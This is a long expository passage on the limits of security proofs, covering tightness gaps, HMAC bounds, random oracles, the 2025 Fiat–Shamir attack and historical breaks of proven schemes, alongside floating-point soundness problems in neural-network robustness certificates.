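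*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) showed how to waste less of F's work. Coron's wrapper multiplies the target into a random selection of the hashes, returning y × r^e instead of r^e. A forged signature on any of the selected messages gives the solution after division by r. But the wrapper cannot sign those messages itself, so it fails if F requests a signature on one of them. If F requests s signatures, the best choice is to select about one hash in s + 1, and the wrapper then succeeds with a probability of about ε/(2.718 × s). This probability no longer depends on the number of hashes, which helps because a signer can refuse to sign more than, say, 2^30 messages but cannot stop an attacker from computing hashes.

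### The tightness gap in numbers

Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as follows. An attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε. The reduction uses it to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The gap is

> T′ε / (Tε′).

An attack takes time T/ε per success, and solving the hard problem takes T′/ε′. Dividing T′/ε′ by the gap therefore gives the least time per success that the proof allows for an attack. A tight proof has a gap close to 1. For Full Domain Hash, T and T′ are similar, so the gap is about q in the original proof and 2.718 × s in Coron's.

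Suppose that inverting RSA costs 2^112 steps. The last column shows how long a single processor would need at a billion steps per second.

| Proof | Gap | Guaranteed cost of a forgery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight proof | 1 | 2^112 | 160 quadrillion years |
| Coron, 2^30 signatures | 2^31.4 | 2^80.6 | 56 million years |
| Bellare and Rogaway, 2^60 hashes | 2^60 | 2^52 | 52 days |

(Without the constant 2.718, Coron's figure would be 2^82.)

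The original theorem's figure of 2^52 guarantees nothing about a forger that computes 2^60 hashes, because computing them already takes more than 2^52 steps. The theorem rules out certain success only for forgers that take fewer than about 2^56 steps, because such a forger can compute at most 2^56 hashes, and 2^56 × 2^56 is 2^112.

### Why a loose proof is not an attack

The loss in these proofs comes from the wrapper, which discards most of F's forgeries. The proof doesn't help anyone forge signatures faster, and Bellare and Rogaway state that they do not consider Full Domain Hash a bad scheme. They rank it above the RSA signature standards of the time, which had no such proof.

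The gap matters when someone chooses a key size. Using an estimate of how much computation it takes to invert RSA, Bellare and Rogaway calculated that Full Domain Hash needs a 3,447-bit modulus for the guarantee that a tight scheme gives with 1,024 bits, a recommended size in 1996. The work of signing grows roughly with the cube of the length, so each signature would take about 38 times as much computation. A company that uses Full Domain Hash with 1,024 bits and still cites the proof is claiming that forging signatures is about as hard as inverting RSA, which the theorem does not show.

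Bellare and Rogaway's own solution was to change the scheme. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS), the signer adds a fresh random seed to each message before hashing it. The wrapper can then put the target into every hash that F requests directly, and still answer signature requests by using new seeds. The probability of forging exceeds that of inverting RSA by only a small added term, instead of being q times as large. This term depends on the lengths of the seed and of a hash inside the scheme. When both are 128 bits, as in their illustration, the term is about 2% for a forger that computes 2^60 hashes. Their statement that the probability of forging is "almost equally low" as that of inverting RSA therefore requires a longer seed and hash.

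### Four explanations for a large gap

Koblitz and Menezes list four things that a large gap can mean, and there are examples of each:

1. **There is a better proof, perhaps for a slightly different scheme.** PSS is an example. Bernstein (2008) gives a tight proof for a close relative of Full Domain Hash that uses square roots, as Rabin's scheme does, and needs no random seed.
2. **A stronger assumption makes a tight proof possible.** *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash* justifies the use of a small N in the original scheme by assuming that it is hard to tell whether certain primes divide a secret number belonging to the key. This may well be true, but it is a stronger assumption than the hardness of inverting RSA.
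3. **No tight proof exists, but a convincing informal argument suggests that the parameters are safe.** Koblitz and Menezes are the best-known critics of loose proofs, yet in 2004 they conjectured that forging Full Domain Hash signatures is no easier than inverting RSA.
4. **The gap reflects a real weakness.** The designers of a signature scheme called MQDSS had a proof without concrete numbers, and chose parameters from the best known attacks on the underlying problem. They aimed for a security level of 2^128. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in 2^95 operations. This did not contradict the proof.

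Koblitz and Menezes call the last possibility a "nightmare scenario" and argue against dismissing a large gap until that scenario has been ruled out. This seems right for a new scheme. For Full Domain Hash, decades without a better attack are some evidence, independent of the proof, that the gap is harmless.

Tightness can also be a poor guide to which design is safer. Koblitz and Menezes compare giving all users the same elliptic curve, the mathematical structure behind many public-key systems, with giving each user a different one. With a shared curve, there is an easy, tight proof that finding any one user's key is as hard as finding the key of a user named in advance. With different curves, no tight proof is known. But using different curves hardly helps an attacker, so it would be odd to conclude that keys are safer when everyone shares a curve.

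### Proofs that guaranteed nothing at the sizes in use

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n and outputting the last few bits of each result. Taking more bits per squaring makes it faster. For large n, the number of bits one can safely take has been proved to grow in proportion to log log n. For a 768-bit n, log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6, and some authors concluded that 9 bits were safe. But the theorem allows any constant factor and applies only when n is large enough.

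Koblitz and Menezes put the 768-bit n and 9 bits into the best available concrete versions of the theorem. One version guaranteed security against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, and the other against attackers whose running time was below 2 to a large negative power. No attacker is that fast, so neither version ruled out any attack.

QUAD, a stream cipher (which encrypts data with a long stream of random-looking bits), had a loose security proof based on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. In a 2006 talk, its designers reported speeds for three sets of parameters. Yang and colleagues then broke the cipher with one set, solved the underlying equations for another, and showed that the proof gave no guarantee for the third. The parameters had been kept small for speed, but the proof gives a guarantee only if they are large.

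An even larger gap appears in lattice-based cryptography, which includes NIST's ML-DSA. A theorem by Regev links typical instances of Learning With Errors to the hardest instances of a lattice problem. Supporters often cite such theorems as a special advantage of lattice schemes. Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2^504 for one reasonable choice of parameters. A link this loose gives no numerical assurance about a real key, so that assurance has to come from the failure of direct attacks on Learning With Errors.

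### The dispute over HMAC

The fiercest argument about what a bound means concerned HMAC, a method for tagging messages with a shared secret key. Web browsers, remote-login software and one-time-password apps use it. HMAC is built on a hash function, which processes a message block by block with a smaller routine called the compression function. The first security proof for HMAC assumed that the hash function resists certain collisions (two messages with the same hash). Attacks then showed that this assumption was false for MD5 and SHA-1, the usual hash functions at the time, although nobody had broken HMAC itself.

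*New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) removed the assumption. Its proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC, requires only that the compression function, used with a secret key, be hard to tell apart from a random function. To get a number from the theorem, Bellare assumed that the best attack on the compression function is to guess the key. For messages of 2^20 blocks (64 megabytes), this gave security up to about 2^44 tagged messages with MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1.

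Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that this assumption did not fit the proof. The reduction turns an attack on NMAC into an attack on the compression function, but the resulting attack includes the pair of messages most likely to collide. That pair must exist, but nobody knows how to find it. The theorem is therefore useful only if the compression function also withstands attacks that contain information nobody could compute in practice.

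Attacks of that kind can do much better than guessing the key. For example, some input makes the fifth bit of the compression function's output 1 for more keys than any other input does. An attacker who somehow knew this input could request its output and use the fifth bit to guess whether the function was real or random. Koblitz and Menezes repeated Bellare's calculation with such attacks and obtained at most 2^22 messages for MD5, or about four million.

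*The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) documents what followed. Koblitz and Menezes had said the proof had a "fundamental flaw". Bellare objected to the word "flaw", and the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell replied that there was no error, because the proof used a standard model that permits such attacks. Within a month, Koblitz and Menezes had changed "flaw" to "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint". Both sides had a point, since the theorem was correct but the number derived from it was not justified.

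In a 2014 revision, Bellare accepted that the earlier estimate had been too optimistic. The revised estimate uses a version of the reduction that spells out how to construct the attack on the compression function, so key guessing is again a reasonable benchmark. This version is looser:

| Estimate for messages of 2^20 blocks | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare, 2006 | 2^44 | 2^60 |
| Koblitz and Menezes, recalculation | at most 2^22 | at most 2^30 |
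| Bellare, 2014 | 2^36 | 2^46.7 |
| Best known general attack | 2^54 | 2^70 |

The critics also made a mistake in claiming a better bound of their own. Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár (2014), in *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC*, refuted that bound by constructing a compression function for which an attack exceeds it. They also gave a new proof with an explicit reduction and showed that its bound is close to the best possible under the same assumption. If key guessing is the best attack on the compression function, the new bound supports between 2^44 and 2^54 messages for MD5, depending on how one counts the reduction's running time. Bellare's original number was therefore about right or even cautious, but the 2006 argument did not establish it.

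Specialists took eight years to settle what one theorem about HMAC, a widely deployed system, meant in numbers. A regulator who had read only that HMAC was "provably secure" would not have known that this was in question. Koblitz and Menezes applied the same standard to their own work in *Another Look at Security Theorems for 1-Key Nested MACs* (2013), where they prove a theorem about HMAC and similar methods and then explain why it is of doubtful value for judging the real-world security of those methods.

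### The case for concrete bounds

Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, concluded that attempts to break systems and sound engineering remain important for confidence in a protocol. Few defenders of security proofs would disagree. Their answer to loose bounds is to state them numerically and tighten them. Bellare argues that this makes security a matter of degree, so a designer can compare two schemes that both have proofs. It also gives attacks a new role, because the best known attack sets an upper bound on the computation needed to break a scheme, while the proof sets a lower bound. When the two bounds meet, the security of the scheme is known.

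For CBC MAC, the older tagging method from the first section, the proven bound nearly matches the best known attack. With blocks of l bits, known attacks succeed after about 2^(l/2) messages, and the proof rules out attacks that use substantially fewer. For Full Domain Hash, the gap between the proof and the best known attack remains large.

In *Securing the Standards*, Davis (2023) gives tighter proofs for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, including a tight one for the mode in which the two sides already share a key. Davis also compares how large the elliptic-curve group must be for 128-bit and 192-bit security under the old and new bounds. Engineers need this comparison because the curves in a deployed standard are difficult to change. The tighter proof for the main mode relies on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which Davis supports with an argument in an idealized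 model, so some of the gain may come from assuming more.

Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain in *Another look at tightness II* that leading researchers often fail to take large tightness gaps seriously, even for protocols of practical importance. Koblitz and Menezes add that standards bodies generally ignore these gaps when they recommend parameters. Tight proofs for TLS 1.3 are welcome, but they do not help with the many schemes whose parameters are based only on the difficulty of the underlying problem.

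### Many users

Most classic definitions of security involve one user and one key, but real attackers can choose among millions of users. If an attack succeeds against a given user with probability ε, then against n users the chance of at least one success may be close to nε for about the same effort. For example, if ε is one in a billion and there are 100 million users, that chance could be about one in ten.

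A security proof for one user usually extends to n users, but with a bound that is looser by a factor of n. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) showed that this gap can reflect a real weakness in message-tagging schemes. Their attack on n users is n times faster than the best general attack on one, because each guessed key can be checked against every user. With 80-bit keys and a million users, the work falls from 2^80 to about 2^60. In *Another look at HMAC*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) report that NIST's version of HMAC has a proof for a single user but is open to a practical attack when there are many.

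The problem is often easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. In the example above, adding twenty bits to the key compensates for having a million users. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, debated a similar fix for Schnorr signatures, a scheme based on elliptic curves. After Bernstein found an error in the proof that many users are as safe as one, the Task Force required signers to include their public key in the hash, which restored a tight link between the security of many users and that of one. Koblitz and Menezes find this peculiar, because the usual proofs for a single user are very loose and leave a much larger gap than the one the Task Force closed.

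### Looseness in robustness certificates

A loose robustness certificate is harder to misread than a loose security proof because its stated radius already reflects the looseness. Interval bounds certified the small network of the previous section only up to 0.25, half the true limit, and 0.25 is the radius stated in the certificate. With a security proof, people tend to quote the difficulty of the hard problem, which the theorem assumes, and have to work out for themselves what the theorem guarantees. The equivalent mistake with a certificate would be to report the distance at which known attacks begin to succeed as the certified radius.

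Loose certificates can also lead people to mistake "not certified" for "not robust". Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model, so a buyer who compares two models evaluated with different verifiers may reject the more robust one. A regulator who sets a minimum certified accuracy would also reward developers for making their models easier to verify, even if the models become no more robust.

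The low numbers also give developers a reason to relax soundness. In randomized smoothing, they can do this openly by accepting a higher error rate. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies, raising the allowed error rate from 0.1% to 5% makes it fifty times higher but increases the radius only from 1.23 to 1.37. Replacing a rigorous bound inside the verifier with an approximation can increase the radius much more, but then nobody can say how often the certificates are false. A loose but sound certificate is better evidence for a safety case than a larger radius that relies on such an approximation.

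### Many inputs

The many-users problem has a counterpart in smoothing, where each certificate has a small chance of being false. An error rate of 0.1% allows up to about a thousand false certificates in a million. If every certificate carries the full 0.1% risk and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is already 63% among the first 1,000. A safety case that relies on every certificate being true must therefore state the error rate for the whole set. To keep the chance of even one false certificate in a million below 0.1%, each one needs an error rate of one in a billion, which takes three times as many noisy copies when the votes are unanimous.

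A false certificate does less immediate harm than a stolen key, because harm follows only if someone or something makes a change to the input, within the stated radius, that alters the model's answer.

Inputs without a certificate are usually a larger problem than errors in the certificates. The warehouse's certified accuracy is 94%, so if a million parcels resemble its test photographs, about 60,000 of them will lack a certified correct classification, however small the error rate of each certificate.

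## What is a proof worth when it rests on an idealized model?

The proofs for Full Domain Hash treat the hash function as perfectly random, and no real hash function is. Even a tight bound therefore applies only to an idealized version of the scheme. Most robustness certificates also idealize the system, by assuming that computers calculate with exact real numbers. In both fields, researchers have found cases where the theorem is true and the real system still fails.

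### The random oracle model

In the random oracle model, nobody can compute the hash function on their own, so everyone, including the attacker, has to send each input to an outside party called the oracle. The oracle answers a new input with a fresh random number and a repeated input with the same number as before. Written out in full for 256-bit inputs, such a function would be a table with more than 10^77 rows, whereas a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short program that anyone can download.

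The proof for Full Domain Hash needs a random oracle because its wrapper has to see the forger's hash requests and choose the answers. With a real hash function, the forger would compute its own hashes, and the wrapper could do neither. Bellare and Rogaway introduced the random oracle model in 1993 so that cryptographers could prove results about efficient schemes like this one. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the cryptographer Ran Canetti says it is hard to find an application today whose security analysis does not use the model.

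Koblitz and Menezes relay Bernstein's suggestion that such a proof be read as covering every attack that does not exploit any feature of the hash function. The assumption that attacks will not exploit any feature is much stronger than the usual requirements for hash functions, such as collision resistance. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* (2025), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compares switching to a real hash function to putting cooking fat in a car engine, which voids the warranty even though the car may still run.

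### Schemes that fail with every hash function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2004) constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. So even if a proof covers everything except the hash function, an attack on the real scheme does not necessarily point to a flaw in that particular function, and a better one may not fix it.

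Such a scheme contains a backdoor that anyone can use if they can supply a short program for the hash function. A random oracle has no short program, so nobody can use the backdoor in the model, and the security proof holds. A real hash function has a public program, so anyone can use it. Canetti and colleagues also showed how to turn any scheme that is secure in the model into a sabotaged version that is equally secure there. A proof in the model is therefore not enough to distinguish a good scheme from a sabotaged one. Bellare and Rogaway had themselves warned against taking such a proof as a guarantee for implementations.

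Koblitz and Menezes reply that nobody would deploy a scheme like this. In their 2019 survey (last updated in 2021), they argue that the only known failures of the random oracle model involve contrived protocols that violate obvious cryptographic principles. They consider the effort to avoid random oracles partly misdirected. By the end of 2018, about 300 articles had "without random oracles" in the title, and some of the resulting schemes are easier to attack in ways that their proofs do not cover.

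One example is a variant of RSA signatures by Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin. Suppose Bob signs a message that entitles him to lottery winnings. With this variant, a thief can easily create a new public key under which Bob's signature also passes as the thief's own. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack. The standard definition of a secure signature does not cover the attack, because it requires the attacker to forge signatures under Bob's key.

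The other example concerns pairing-based protocols, which use a special operation on elliptic curves called a pairing. An attacker may be able to learn a secret by disturbing the hardware during a calculation and studying the faulty result. Cryptographers designed some of these protocols to avoid random oracles, and the feature that makes the new proof possible also makes this attack possible. Koblitz and Menezes report that these are essentially the only protocols with a known direct vulnerability to the attack on the pairing step.

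### Generic groups

Koblitz and Menezes are much harsher about another idealization, the generic group model. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the points on an elliptic curve. Many schemes rely on the difficulty of finding a discrete logarithm, the number of times a known element must be combined with itself to reach a given result. In the generic group model, the attacker sees only random labels for the elements and has to ask an oracle to combine them. Victor Shoup proved that such an attacker needs about √q steps to find a discrete logarithm in a group of q elements, where q is prime. For a group of about 2^256 elements, that is about 2^128 steps.

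A well-designed hash function has no visible structure to exploit, but every group used in cryptography has some. The elements of the group in DSA, an older signature standard, are whole numbers modulo a prime p. Whole numbers can often be factored into small primes, and attacks that exploit this are why p needs at least 2,048 bits, when a few hundred would be enough against generic attacks. A point on an elliptic curve has two coordinates, and a later attack on Bluetooth pairing used these coordinates, which an earlier security proof had ignored.

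Confidence in well-chosen elliptic curves comes from three decades of failed attacks, not from the generic group model. Koblitz and Menezes therefore object when authors advertise a scheme as secure without random oracles but rely on generic groups elsewhere. For example, a signature scheme by Boneh and Boyen has a proof without random oracles, but the proof assumes that an unusual problem is hard, and the evidence for that assumption came from the generic group model.

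### The Fiat–Shamir transform

In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a protocol that nobody had designed to fail (*How to Prove False Statements*), which cast doubt on the claim that only contrived protocols fail. The weak point was the Fiat–Shamir transform, which turns an exchange between two parties into a written proof that anyone can check.

Quanta Magazine explains the transform with a homework example. A teacher wants to check 100 answers by grading only ten. The student first locks each answer in a box, and the teacher then picks ten boxes at random. If half the answers are wrong, the chance of picking ten correct ones is about one in 1,700. But this convinces only the teacher, because other people can't rule out that the two agreed on the picks in advance.

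In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting a hash function make the picks. The student locks the answers by publishing a hash of each one, then hashes those values to learn which boxes to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. A student who changes an answer to suit the picks also changes the hashes, and therefore the picks. The student can still try repeatedly, so real systems make the chance of success per attempt far smaller than one in 1,700.

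David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure in the random oracle model. Schnorr signatures and ML-DSA use it, as do many blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. These blockchains are slow, so outside servers do most of their calculations. Each server returns a short proof that it ran the right program and got the stated result.

### What the 2025 attack broke

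The attack targets a proof system based on the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol. A dishonest prover may choose the program that the proof is about, and that program can be complex enough to contain the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues constructed a program that computes the challenge in advance and adjusts its output so that a false claim looks right at the point the verifier checks, and the verifier always accepts it. This cannot happen in the random oracle model, because no program can contain a random oracle.

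The attack also extends to nearly any program. A dishonest prover can rewrite the program so that it computes the same results, and can then "prove" that it produced an output of the prover's choice. Testing the rewritten program would not reveal the problem, because its results are all correct. Security therefore depends on the program's code as well as on what it computes.

Cryptographers had known since 2001 that the transform can fail, but only for protocols built to make it fail. A 2019 attack came closer to practice but still needed at least one contrived component. The GKR-based system had been widely studied, and the company Polyhedra had deployed a version of it. Switching to another hash function does not help, since the attack can be adapted to any of them. Koblitz and Menezes's claim therefore needs qualifying, because only the program was contrived in this attack on a natural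 protocol.

The attack did not break any hash function, the conversational version of the protocol is still secure, and the 1996 theorem is still true. Signature schemes are not affected, because a signer proves one fixed kind of statement and the attacker has no program to choose. Khovratovich and colleagues do not expect their attack to work where people use GKR only for a few very simple calculations, but they caution that a protocol without a known attack is not necessarily secure.

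The paper's origin shows how little of this theory had reached practitioners. In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest cryptocurrencies, asked Rothblum to review a planned prize for attacks on the transform. Rothblum pointed out that contrived counterexamples had existed for decades. According to Quanta Magazine, he was startled that the foundation's cryptographers did not know of them.

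### How serious was it?

The security writer Bruce Schneier did not expect the attack on the Fiat-Shamir transform to lead to any practical break. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he called the situation "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" than earlier ones. He considered the result important mainly because it makes a general security proof for the transform impossible.

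Green was undecided. At best, developers, who should already be checking programs for backdoors, would have to check for one more kind. At worst, one malicious program could undermine honest ones in systems that bundle many proofs into one, though Green doubted this could happen. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, Green also questioned how popular the GKR-based system was, and noted that GKR's designers had hinted in 2015 that the transform might not suit it.

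Some of the cryptographers interviewed by Quanta Magazine were more worried. Canetti called it "probably a pretty serious attack", because programmers often modify code and a malicious change to complex code is hard to spot. Eylon Yogev believed thieves could easily use it to steal money. Justin Thaler was more concerned in the near term about ordinary bugs, and thought people would choose more efficient programs over malicious ones.

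Much of this disagreement depends on who writes the program. The attack requires the attacker to supply the program, which a service that accepts programs from strangers allows. A company that proves statements about one program it wrote and audited gives an attacker little opportunity. Auditors also cannot reject every program that contains the hash function, because systems that check proofs inside other proofs need it there. The random oracle model cannot describe such systems.

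### Repairs to the transform

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only programs that are too simple to compute the hash function, and Polyhedra quickly released a patch along these lines. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call this restriction "highly impractical", because designers make hash functions simple and proof systems have to handle large programs. They instead add a puzzle that the prover has to solve before computing the challenge. Solving it takes more work than the program can do, but checking the solution takes the verifier little time.

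Arnon and Yogev proved their version of the transform secure in a different idealized model, where the program can also consult the random oracle. The ordinary transform fails in this model, so the model captures the known attacks, which the original model did not. But the new model is still an idealization, and they acknowledge that an attack outside it remains possible. Their proof covers only three-message protocols.

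*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extends the attack to another class of proof systems, including variants of Spartan and Aurora, in which software generates the statement to prove from a program. Fenzi proposes repairing these systems by computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. The repaired system is provably about as secure as the underlying protocol is for statements not generated from a program. The proof does not show how secure that is with a real hash function.

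Researchers have proved the Fiat–Shamir transform secure for some protocols without random oracles, but according to Arnon and Yogev, the methods have limited practical use and are often slow. New proofs for practical systems still use the random oracle model. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for several systems, including the popular Plonk. The details of the transform are also not yet standardized. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, specifies how to feed the prover's messages into the hash function.

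### Exact arithmetic in robustness certificates

Computers run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by subtracting first. A network adds thousands of numbers, so its output depends slightly on the number format and the order of the additions.

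Rounding in either the verifier's calculation or the network's can affect a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, assume exact arithmetic in both.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) examined rounding errors in the computed radius. For a linear classifier with two classes, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest input with a different label. If rounding makes the result slightly too large, an input with a different label may lie inside the certified radius. Jin and colleagues searched for such inputs and found them in over 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers. On handwritten digits, they succeeded in up to 23% of attempts on a linear classifier and up to 15% on a neural network.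 In these tests, they also used floating point to measure the size of each change to the input. When they required the true size of the change to lie within the radius, they still sometimes succeeded, but less often.

Many of these violations are harmless in practice. If the true distance is 1 and the computed radius exceeds it by a trillionth, the guarantee is false, but an attacker gains almost nothing. Jin and colleagues show that shrinking every radius slightly is not enough to restore the guarantee, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Their attack could still succeed after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval contains the true value.

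### Certificates for networks that round

Murray tested a Lipschitz certifier that uses exact fractions, so its own calculation has no rounding errors. Its developers had formally verified it, meaning they had a computer-checked proof that it was correct. That proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. Lipschitz certificates usually understate a network's robustness, so that margin might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

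Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers in the test, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. The largest of these radii is less than a thousandth of the smallest difference between pixel values in an 8-bit image. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate.

Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the standard radius, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for the altered clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 classifier. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss cases.

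Raising the Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so a network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead computes the largest error rounding can cause anywhere within the radius. An input gets a certificate only if the winning class leads by more than this error and the usual Lipschitz allowance combined. The method rejects every false certificate Murray had found. The table shows how much it lowers certified accuracy when the networks run on 32-bit numbers. The last column uses a more precise run of the network to measure part of the error.

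| Test set | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding error bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Accounting for rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the radius. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost far more there, dropping from 41.26% to 3.00% even though Murray had set it up to undercount the rounding. With 64-bit numbers, neither verifier lost any certified accuracy.

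*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that a verifier also has to account for the computer on which the network will run. Graphics processors perform many additions at once, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs when run with a particular number format or order of additions. Every verifier they tested approved networks that failed in this way. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it still analyses a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

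The most damaging results of Murray and of Szász and colleagues require an attacker who can tamper with the network's weights, much as the attack on the Fiat–Shamir transform requires a dishonest prover who chooses the program. Rounding at 32-bit precision seems to be a minor problem for a network that a company trained itself and kept secure, but certificates for a network downloaded from strangers need a method that accounts for rounding.

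### Removed, bounded or only trusted

A reviewer can ask whether an idealization can be removed, whether the error it causes can be bounded, or whether we can only trust that it does no harm. Using exact fractions removes rounding from the verifier's own calculation. Murray's method bounds the rounding error in the network and includes that bound in the certificate. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as another way to limit the error.

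The bound for CBC MAC, the tagging method from the first section, includes a term, ε, for the difference between the block cipher and a random function. This term can be small because the attacker does not know the key. No small ε exists for the difference between a hash function and a random oracle, because the hash function in these schemes has no secret key. Anyone can run its code and compare the results, so telling the two apart is trivial.

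| Idealization | What a reviewer can ask for | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic in the verifier | Exact fractions, or intervals with safe rounding | The verifier's code |
| Exact arithmetic in the network | A bound on rounding error across the whole radius | That the product's hardware and software round as assumed |
| Random oracle | A proof without it, if a practical one exists | That no attack exploits the hash function's code |
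| Generic group | Evidence from attacks on the actual group | That no attack exploits the group's structure |

Removing an idealization is not always an improvement, as the variant of RSA signatures that avoids random oracles shows. When an idealization can only be taken on trust, the most important considerations are how well it has withstood attacks and whether an attacker can choose the program or network that the proof is about. Random oracles have a good record for signatures but a worse one for proofs about arbitrary programs.

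When rounding error can be bounded, it is better to compute the bound than to trust that the error is harmless. Suppose the warehouse's certificates assume exact arithmetic, but the camera runs its classifier on 16-bit numbers to save power. At that precision, Murray's method could not certify any input for any network in the study. Dust might still not change the labels, but the certified accuracy of 94% would not establish that. The company could run the classifier on 32-bit numbers and compute new certificates that include the rounding error.

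## How were cryptographic systems with security proofs broken?

In the late 1990s, the cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that a security proof leaves attackers only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Attackers have since broken many schemes that had proofs, rarely by solving the hard problem. Some failures came from idealized models, as in the attack on the Fiat–Shamir transform, or from loose bounds. In other cases, the proof covered a slightly different scheme, assumed too weak an attacker, or contained a mistake.

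| What gave way | System | Proof or launch | Fault found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the scheme | Bluetooth pairing | 2009 | 2018 | 9 years |
| Definition of the attacker | Encryption in TLS 1.0 | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years |
| Definition of the attacker | Encryption in TLS 1.1 | 2011 | 2013 | 2 years |
| The proof itself | OAEP, used in RSA encryption | 1994 | 2001 | 7 years |
| The proof itself | OCB2, authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2018 | 14 years |
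| The proof itself | KINDI, key exchange | 2017 | 2026 | 9 years |
| Belief about hardness | HAWK signatures | 2022 | 2024 and 2026 | 2 and 4 years |
| The statement proved | Zcash's Orchard pool | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years |

The accounts of Bluetooth, TLS, OAEP and OCB2 below come mostly from Koblitz and Menezes, who criticize security proofs and chose their examples to support that criticism.

### A different scheme from the one in use

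When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key over a radio channel that strangers can access. Each device sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, then computes and displays a six-digit number from the data they exchanged. If an attacker has replaced a point in transit, the two numbers should differ, and the owner will notice when comparing them. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this method.

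In Lindell's proof, the six-digit number depends on both coordinates of the point, but in the Bluetooth standard it depends on only one. Biham and Neumann showed in 2018 that an attacker can change the other coordinate without affecting the displayed numbers. Both devices then have a 25% chance of ending up with a key that the attacker knows. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations, when manufacturers were shipping about one Bluetooth product a year for every two people. In Lindell's version of the protocol, comparing the numbers would have exposed the attack in all but about one case in a million.

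A proof can also lead designers to remove a safeguard. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a faster variant of a key-agreement method called MQV, with a security proof. MQV included a check on the other party's public key to stop a known attack. Krawczyk left this check out of HMQV because the proof did not seem to need it. Two years later Menezes found flaws in the proof, and some versions of HMQV turned out to be vulnerable to the attack that the check prevents.

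### Attackers who could do more than the definition allowed

TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, used to add a tamper-detecting tag to each message, pad the result to a whole number of blocks, and encrypt it. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that tagging and then encrypting in this way is secure, and assured users that the implementations of the time were safe. But the proof left out the padding and assumed a fresh random starting value for encrypting each message. Both simplifications later led to attacks.

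In 2003, Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of encrypted messages by altering the messages and measuring how long the receiver took to reject them. The timing showed whether the padding or the tag was wrong. In 2011, Duong and Rizzo exploited the starting value, which TLS 1.0 copied from the end of the previous encrypted message instead of choosing at random.

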